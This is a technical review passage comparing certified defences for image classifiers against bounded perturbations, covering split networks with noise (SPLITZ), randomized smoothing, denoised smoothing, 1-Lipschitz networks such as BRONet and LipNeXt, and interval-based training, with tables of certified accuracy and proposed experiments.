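A split network's effective noise level can vary from image to image while its certificate stays valid, because σ is fixed and only the local Lipschitz constant changes. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) shows that with input smoothing, choosing a separate σ for each image can make the certificate false unless σ changes slowly enough from one input to the next.

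For example, let the base classifier return class A for values between −3 and 3 and class B otherwise. At x = 0 with σ = 1, class A gets 99.7% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius of 2.78. But if the method uses σ = 5 at x = 1, class A gets only 44% of the votes and loses, although x = 1 is well within that radius.

One remedy is to store the ball certified for each input and shrink any later ball that would overlap it, but the radii then depend on the order in which the inputs arrive. SPLITZ certifies each image independently. L(x, γ) limits how far a nearby image can move at the split point, where the noise is the same for all images.

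Input smoothing can also benefit from noise levels that vary with the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* reports relative improvements of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% over earlier methods of this kind at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. A fair test of the split would have to compare it with such a method.

### Average certified radii at equal σ

Zhong and Tandon compare average certified radii (ACR) at equal σ. If the first part of SPLITZ has a Lipschitz constant below 1, this comparison gives SPLITZ more effective input noise than its competitors.

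On handwritten digits with σ = 0.5, SPLITZ has an average certified radius (ACR) of 2.059. Methods that add this noise to the image cannot certify a radius above 3.81σ, or about 1.9, for any image, so the average for SPLITZ is higher than their maximum. Ordinary smoothing has an ACR of 1.553, about 81% of that maximum, so even a perfect classifier could have added only about 0.35. The effective input noise of SPLITZ must have averaged at least 2.059/3.81 ≈ 0.54, and was probably much higher.

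If the first part's constant was near the training target of 0.5, SPLITZ with σ = 0.5 should be compared with other methods at σ = 1.0. The table gives the best competing ACR at each noise level:

| Dataset | Best other method, σ = 0.5 | Best other method, σ = 1.0 | SPLITZ, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.697 | 1.823 | 2.059 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.737 | 0.816 | 0.924 |
| ImageNet | 0.846 | 1.047 | 0.968 |

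At equal σ, SPLITZ leads by 21% on digits, 25% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on ImageNet. With the rough match, it leads by 13% on digits and CIFAR-10 but trails by about 8% on ImageNet. This match is a guess, because Zhong and Tandon do not report the Lipschitz constants reached in training. If the constant were 0.3, the matching input noise would be about 1.7, a level missing from their table.

SPLITZ's use of fewer noisy copies on ImageNet also affects the comparison. Sun and colleagues show that the number of copies alone can change which of two classifiers scores higher. Their example compares a trivial classifier for two equally common classes with one that has p = 0.9 on every input. At σ = 1, the trivial classifier has the higher ACR with 50 copies (0.565 against 0.544) but the lower ACR with 100 (0.750 against 0.756).

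### An orthogonal first layer

Zeng and colleagues provide the closest existing comparison at equal effective noise. Their version with a single orthogonal layer has L = 1, so the same σ gives the same effective input noise as in ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its ACR differed from that of ordinary smoothing by less than 2% at all three noise levels. Its accuracy under noise was 0.6 points lower at σ = 0.25, 0.7 points higher at σ = 0.5 and 1.2 points higher at σ = 1.0. These small differences are consistent with the result for linear layers and show no clear gain from moving the noise.

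Zhong and Tandon's test of smoothing with an orthogonal first layer gave these certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Radius | Ordinary smoothing | Orthogonal first layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61.0% | 63.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.0% | 45.9% |
| 0.75 | 32.0% | 28.9% |
| 1.0 | 22.0% | 19.2% |

On ImageNet, too, the orthogonal version was slightly ahead at the smallest radius and behind at all larger ones.

The meaning of this result depends on where the noise was added, which the paper does not state outright. It describes the method as an orthogonal convolutional layer followed by a randomized smoothing model, and elsewhere places this layer in the classifier's "left half", its name for the part before the noise. This suggests that the noise came after the layer. If so, the comparison is a second test of splitting at nearly equal effective noise, and splitting brought no gain at large radii. If the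 noise was added to the image, the comparison only tests whether an orthogonal layer helps ordinary smoothing.

Because only a penalty encouraged orthogonality, the layer's constant may also have differed somewhat from 1.

### Why the noise level may not explain the whole gain

The certified-accuracy tables are better evidence for SPLITZ than the ACR table, because they report each competing method's best result from noise levels up to 1.0, without restricting it to the σ that SPLITZ used. SPLITZ still clearly leads at large radii on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits.

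The other methods may have needed noise above 1.0 to be competitive at these radii, though the ACR table gives some reason to doubt this. When σ doubles from 0.5 to 1.0, the ACR of SmoothMix on digits rises only from 1.694 to 1.823. On CIFAR-10, ordinary smoothing gains very little (0.525 to 0.542), and SmoothAdv, which combines smoothing with adversarial training, falls from 0.684 to 0.660. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* likewise found that the ACR grows with σ up to a point between 0.5 and 1.0 and then declines. But the ACR is an average, so lower accuracy at small radii can offset a gain at large radii, and only a direct test can show whether more noise would have helped there.

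The doubt is weaker for ImageNet, where the best competing ACR still rises from 0.846 to 1.047. Stronger input noise might well remove SPLITZ's small lead there at large radii.

Local constants probably don't explain the gains at the largest radii, because the local bound loses its advantage over the global one in large neighbourhoods. The remaining explanations are the clipped ReLU itself, the penalty on the first layer, or some other difference in training. Any of these could bring a real improvement without the later layers having larger constants.

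### Experiments that would settle the question

A first experiment would compare the two methods at the same effective input noise. It would record L(x, γ) for every test image, average σ/L, and train ordinary smoothing networks at that level, including levels of 1.5 and 2.0. Both methods would need the same network size, training time and number of noisy copies. Comparing vote shares as well as radii would show whether the second part classifies more reliably than a network that receives noisy images.

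SPLITZ also changes the first activation to a clipped ReLU and adds a penalty to the loss, so testing the effect of noise placement requires a separate control that keeps both changes but adds the noise to the image. If this control reached the same certified accuracy as SPLITZ, the gain would come from the architecture or the training.

A variant would move the noise from just after the clipped ReLU to just before it. The part of the network before the noise is then linear, so noise on the image can provably match noise at this position. Any advantage of adding the noise after the clipped ReLU rather than before it would measure the clipped ReLU's contribution.

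Testing the role of differences between layers requires networks whose constants are equal or in reverse order. The test would fix the constants during training, since rescaling a trained network, along with its noise and ceilings, leaves every certificate unchanged. In one network the first layer would have the smallest constant, in a second all layers would have the same constant, and in a third the first layer would have the largest. All three would use the same σ/L and equivalent ceilings. If SPLITZ works because of the differences between layers, its lead over input noise should shrink in the second network and shrink further, or disappear, in the third.

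## Constraining the whole network, or smoothing the whole network, instead

A split network bounds the Lipschitz constant of its first part and smooths the rest. The two older methods each apply one of these steps to the whole network, and according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) they are still the best certified defences against Euclidean perturbations. A 1-Lipschitz network removes the differences between layers by holding every layer's constant at 1, while the guarantee from smoothing at the input doesn't depend on the layers' constants.

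### Holding every layer at 1

Equal constants alone do not help, since rescaling can equalize the layers of a network such as AlexNet without changing any prediction. The product of the constants also has to be small compared with the margins. Most 1-Lipschitz networks use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. A product bound can be loose when one layer's output misses the direction that the next layer amplifies most. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they amplify all directions equally, so the product bound of 1 is usually close to the true constant. The margin certificate becomes M/√2, and computing it takes one run of the network.

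Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at 1. The first, a penalty in the training loss, only brings the constants close to 1. The second uses a formula, such as the Cayley transform, to turn unrestricted weights into orthogonal ones. The third starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the optimizer so that they stay orthogonal.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a formula. From any matrix V with independent columns, they compute

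W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves all perpendicular directions unchanged, so it preserves lengths. For example, if V is the single column (1, 1), W maps (a, b) to (−b, −a). A narrow V keeps the matrix inversion small. The formula is exact, whereas two earlier designs used iterative approximations that could leave a layer's Lipschitz constant above 1. Lai and colleagues call their network BRONet.

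Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, change the optimizer instead. Each training step updates an orthogonal matrix X as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss and remove the component that would make X non-orthogonal.
2. Turn the result into a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A, whose size depends on the learning rate.
3. Replace X by X·exp(A), where exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The transpose of exp(A) is exp(−A), which is also its inverse, so exp(A) is orthogonal and the new X is too.

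Computing exp(A) exactly at every step would be slow, so when A is small, the optimizer uses only the first few terms of its power series. If the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05, it uses I + A + A²/2. Multiplying this matrix by its transpose gives I + A⁴/4, which differs from I by less than half a millionth in any direction. Over 100,000 such steps, these errors could in the worst case stretch some direction by about 2%, so Hu and colleagues replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every epoch.

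LipNeXt also avoids convolutions, which are hard to keep orthogonal. At every position in the image, the network holds a list of values, one for each channel. A block of the network does the following:

1. Add a learned number to all values at each position, so that later steps can distinguish positions.
2. Multiply the list at each position by an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Move one sixteenth of the channels up by one position, and equal shares down, left and right. Values that leave the image at one edge re-enter at the opposite edge.
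4. Multiply each list by Rᵀ and then by a second orthogonal matrix, and add a bias.
5. Replace the values in three quarters of the channels by their absolute values.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The added numbers cancel in the difference between two outputs, the matrices preserve lengths, and the third step only reorders values. Taking absolute values can bring two numbers closer but cannot move them apart. After the last block, the network computes the length of each channel over all positions, an operation that also has a Lipschitz constant of 1.

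Only the third step in a block combines information from different positions. Removing it lowered a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unperturbed images (clean accuracy) from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting all channels instead of a quarter of them gave 79.0%.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem. It states that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around borders preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution merely shifts the image, apart from a possible change of sign. (The theorem needs an image about twice as wide as the kernel. On a ring of three pixels, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances.)

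### What 1-Lipschitz networks can certify

The comparison by Hu and colleagues on CIFAR-10 includes BRONet and three older designs. LiResNet penalizes Lipschitz constants estimated by power iteration. AOL and SLL use layers whose constant is at most 1 but which need not be orthogonal. Papers on these networks usually report radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.28 | Radius 0.42 |
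|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, generated images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
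| LipNeXt, generated images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracy at the two smaller radii, but AOL and SLL do better at a radius of 0.42 when no network uses generated images. Making LipNeXt four times larger raised its clean accuracy but lowered its certified accuracy at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on a small dataset.

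Extra training images made by a diffusion model help far more than extra parameters. The images raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 0.28 by ten points. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy, so the benefit is roughly logarithmic in the amount of data.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for a small and a large radius. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy:

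| Network | Parameters | Trained for radius 0.14 | Trained for radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

The eight-point gain at a radius of 1.0 comes from a comparison with a LiResNet about forty times smaller. At a radius of 0.14, the larger LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that used generated images and had less than a twentieth of the parameters. Size does help within a single design, however. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times wider raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth stopped helping at about 64 layers.

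The drop in clean accuracy is still large. Undefended Inception-v3 reaches about 78% on ImageNet, 21 points more than the best LipNeXt for the small radius and 37 more than the best for the large radius. Lai and colleagues argue that Lipschitz networks have limited complexity and so cannot achieve a large margin on every training image. Their training loss therefore rewards increases in an image's margin less as that margin grows, which leaves more of the network's capacity for other images.

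The certificate is deterministic in theory, but rounding errors can invalidate it in practice. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. Brau and colleagues warn that the validity of LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. They also cite a study that found exploitable errors in the reference code of GloRo, an earlier Lipschitz-based method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten test digits at a radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

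### A denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier

Smoothing needs a base classifier that can handle noise, and most pretrained classifiers cannot. Denoised smoothing solves this by removing the noise before classification. The denoiser and the pretrained classifier together form the base classifier, so the usual guarantee applies without a Lipschitz bound on either.

Carlini and colleagues introduced the version with a diffusion model, which appears as the diffusion denoiser in the comparisons with SPLITZ. Such a model learns to remove noise from images that have been scaled by √a and mixed with Gaussian noise of variance 1 − a, where a runs from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes the procedure for each noisy copy:

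1. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the image.
2. Choose the a for which (1 − a)/a = σ², and multiply the noisy image by √a. It now has the form that the diffusion model expects.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate with the pretrained classifier.

For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8. The second step multiplies the noisy image by 0.894, which leaves noise with a standard deviation of 0.447.

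A certificate typically requires 100,000 noisy copies of the input on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on ImageNet, and every copy passes through both the denoiser and the classifier. Diffusion models normally remove noise in many small steps, but Carlini and colleagues use a single step because many steps would multiply the computation and let errors build up.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) examines the error that remains after one denoising step. The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the difference between the true and the estimated noise (both scaled to standard deviation 1). On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew with σ. The classifier therefore receives images unlike those it was trained on, especially at the noise levels needed for large certified radii.

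To correct this, Hedayatnia and colleagues search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, and train the classifier on the resulting images. This takes much less computation than retraining the diffusion model. They report higher certified accuracy and larger average certified radii than earlier methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) returns to using several denoising steps, each guided by the original image. It tests this method on 250 ImageNet images with a classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. A certified accuracy near 50% measured on 250 images has a standard error of about three points, so the test can detect only large improvements.

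In 2023, Delattre and colleagues improved the certificates of Carlini and colleagues' method without retraining anything. They replace votes with graded scores, which can reduce the sampling error but also the gap between the top two classes. For each image, a small first sample determines which of several conversions from network outputs to scores gives the largest radius. A fresh sample then provides the certificate. Certified accuracy rose as follows:

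| Dataset | Radius | Votes | Graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 74.4% | 76.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 58.3% | 60.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 29.9% | 32.4% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 51.6% | 53.9% |
| ImageNet | 2.0 | 25.5% | 27.4% |
| ImageNet | 3.0 | 14.0% | 14.3% |

The time per image hardly changed on CIFAR-10 and rose by about 9% on ImageNet. At a radius of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images helps more, giving a certified accuracy of 79.3%.

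### Using the network's Lipschitz constant within smoothing

Ordinary smoothing must allow for the worst case, in which the base classifier's output jumps at a boundary. If the classifier's scores have a known Lipschitz constant, they cannot jump, and a larger radius can be proven. Stable layers then contribute to that radius, but only through their effect on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

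Suppose a score lies between 0 and 1 and has Lipschitz constant L. It needs a distance of at least 1/L to rise from 0 to 1, so the steepest possible score is a ramp of width 1/L with slope L. Averaging over noise also averages the slope, and only noisy copies that land on the ramp contribute to it. The averaged score changes fastest when the image lies at the centre of the ramp. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at most

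L · P(|Z| < 1/(2Lσ)),

where Z is a standard normal variable. This is the bound that Delattre and colleagues proved in 2023. With little noise, nearly every copy lands on the ramp and the bound is close to L. With a lot of noise, it approaches 1/(σ√(2π)), the value that smoothing alone guarantees.

The new bound improves most on the better of the two older bounds when those two are equal, at σ = 1/(L√(2π)). The probability is then 0.79, so the new bound is 21% lower than either. The margin certificate divides by the Lipschitz constant, so the radius grows by about 26%.

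Delattre and colleagues tested the bound on a CIFAR-10 network built to have a constant of at most 5. Certified accuracy was:

| Radius | Lipschitz bound alone | Smoothing alone | Combined bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 40.0% | 47.9% | 52.6% |
| 0.19 | 33.6% | 32.0% | 46.2% |
| 0.25 | 27.2% | 28.2% | 39.1% |
| 0.42 | 13.7% | 6.4% | 21.9% |
| 0.5 | 9.2% | 0.0% | 13.5% |

The smoothing column uses the margin certificate with smoothing's Lipschitz constant, not Cohen and colleagues' formula, so it doesn't show the best smoothing can do. The gain at 0.25 is also larger than the theory allows. An image with a radius of 0.25 under the combined bound has a radius of about 0.20 under smoothing alone, so the 39.1% should not exceed the 32.0% listed at 0.19. At least one of the values is probably wrong. The Lipschitz certificate took 0.004 seconds per image, and the other two took 0.9 seconds.

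In 2025, Delattre and colleagues applied the same idea to Cohen and colleagues' formula. The least favourable score is again a ramp, now placed so that its average over the noise equals the observed average p. If q is the probability that a noisy copy lands on this ramp and φ is the standard normal density, the slope of Φ⁻¹(p) is at most

L · q / φ(Φ⁻¹(p)).

The certified radius is Φ⁻¹(p) divided by the largest value of this expression in the neighbourhood of the image. As L grows, the ramp turns into a jump and the expression approaches 1/σ, so the radius approaches the ordinary σΦ⁻¹(p). With L = 4, σ = 0.12 and p = 0.7, the radius increases from 0.063 to about 0.073.

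The formula needs an upper bound on L for the whole network. The 2025 paper compares the product bound with estimates of the local constant for perturbations up to length 0.15:

| Network | Noise in training | Local estimate | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | None | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |
| ResNet-110 | None | 235 | 23 billion |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 billion |
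| ResNet-110 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 132 billion |

The product bound is at most 1.7 times the estimate for LiResNet, which limits the constants during training, but about 35 billion times for the ordinary ResNet-110 trained with the strongest noise. A ramp with a slope of 132 billion is practically a jump, so the new formula would give the ordinary radius.

Training with noise reduced the local estimate of ResNet-110's Lipschitz constant from 235 to 3.8 but did not reduce the product bound. The constants of single layers therefore don't show that the whole network has become much more stable.

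The local estimates come from a gradient search, so they cannot support a certificate. Delattre and colleagues use them only to explain why smoothed networks withstand attacks at larger distances than their certificates cover. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, radii adjusted with these estimates came closer to the accuracy measured under attack. Delattre and colleagues caution that their attack probably overstates the smoothed classifier's robustness because it did not target that classifier directly.

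They conclude that smoothing needs certified bounds on local constants and point to the method of Huang and colleagues. SPLITZ uses that method, but only on the first layer. Extending it through a ResNet-110 would be hard, because the intervals it relies on widen with every layer.

The 2025 paper also improves the statistics. The formula with the runner-up's share p_B needs confidence bounds that hold for all classes at once. With 1,000 classes, the standard correction limits each bound's error probability to one in a million. Delattre and colleagues merge unlikely classes into groups. This usually leaves three to five groups, so each bound can have an error probability of about 200 to 300 in a million with no extra runs of the network. A split network could use the same procedure, since its second part is an ordinary smoothed classifier.

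### A split without noise

TAPS, a training method by Mao and colleagues (2023), also divides the network in two, but adds no noise. It is designed for perturbations that change each pixel by at most a fixed amount. Interval propagation through the first part gives a box containing every output that part can produce under these perturbations. An attack then searches the box for the point where the second part has the highest loss, and training reduces that loss.

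The box is usually too large, so the attack may pick a point that no image can produce and overestimate the loss. It may also miss the worst point in the box and underestimate the loss. Using intervals throughout would constrain the network too strongly, and a network trained with attacks throughout would be hard to certify.

The training loss gives no guarantee, because the errors may not cancel, so a separate verifier has to check the whole network for each image after training. In a split network with noise, the second part needs no such check.

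### Scalability and tight guarantees

ImageNet at a radius of 1.0 allows the most direct comparison, since there are published figures for most of these approaches. (TAPS is missing because it certifies a different kind of perturbation.)

| Approach | Guarantee | What must be bounded | Runs per certificate | Largest dataset | Certified accuracy, ImageNet, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | Deterministic | Every layer | 1 | ImageNet | 22.4% |
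| Ordinary smoothing | Probabilistic | Nothing | 100,000 | ImageNet | 37.0% |
| Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | Probabilistic | Nothing | 10,000, through two networks | ImageNet | 52–54% |
| Smoothing with a network-wide Lipschitz bound | Probabilistic | The whole network | 10,000 | CIFAR-10 | – |
| Split network (SPLITZ) | Probabilistic | The first part | 1 of the first part, 10,000 of the second | ImageNet | 43.2% |

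The networks differ in size and training data, so the last column does not isolate the effect of the method. The denoiser benefits from large pretrained models. The 1-Lipschitz network does better at smaller radii. On CIFAR-10, interpolating between LipNeXt's results at radii of 0.14 and 0.28 gives about 62% at 0.25 without generated images and 72% with them, compared with 71.3% for SPLITZ.

A tight Lipschitz bound currently requires a network designed for it, which excludes most of the best classifiers. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified through its Lipschitz constant at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing works with any classifier, including transformers, but it needs thousands of runs per image and leaves a small probability that the certificate is wrong. The certificate also cannot reflect the network's own stability unless someone can prove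 a useful Lipschitz bound for the network.

In principle, a split network can fall anywhere between these two extremes, depending on where it is split. A longer first part saves computation on each noisy copy, but more layers then need a bound or a constraint. SPLITZ has a single convolution in its first part, so it is close to ordinary smoothing in both the networks it can use and the computation it needs. Zeng and colleagues' version with half its layers orthogonal is nearer the middle, but it still needs as many noisy copies as ordinary smoothing.
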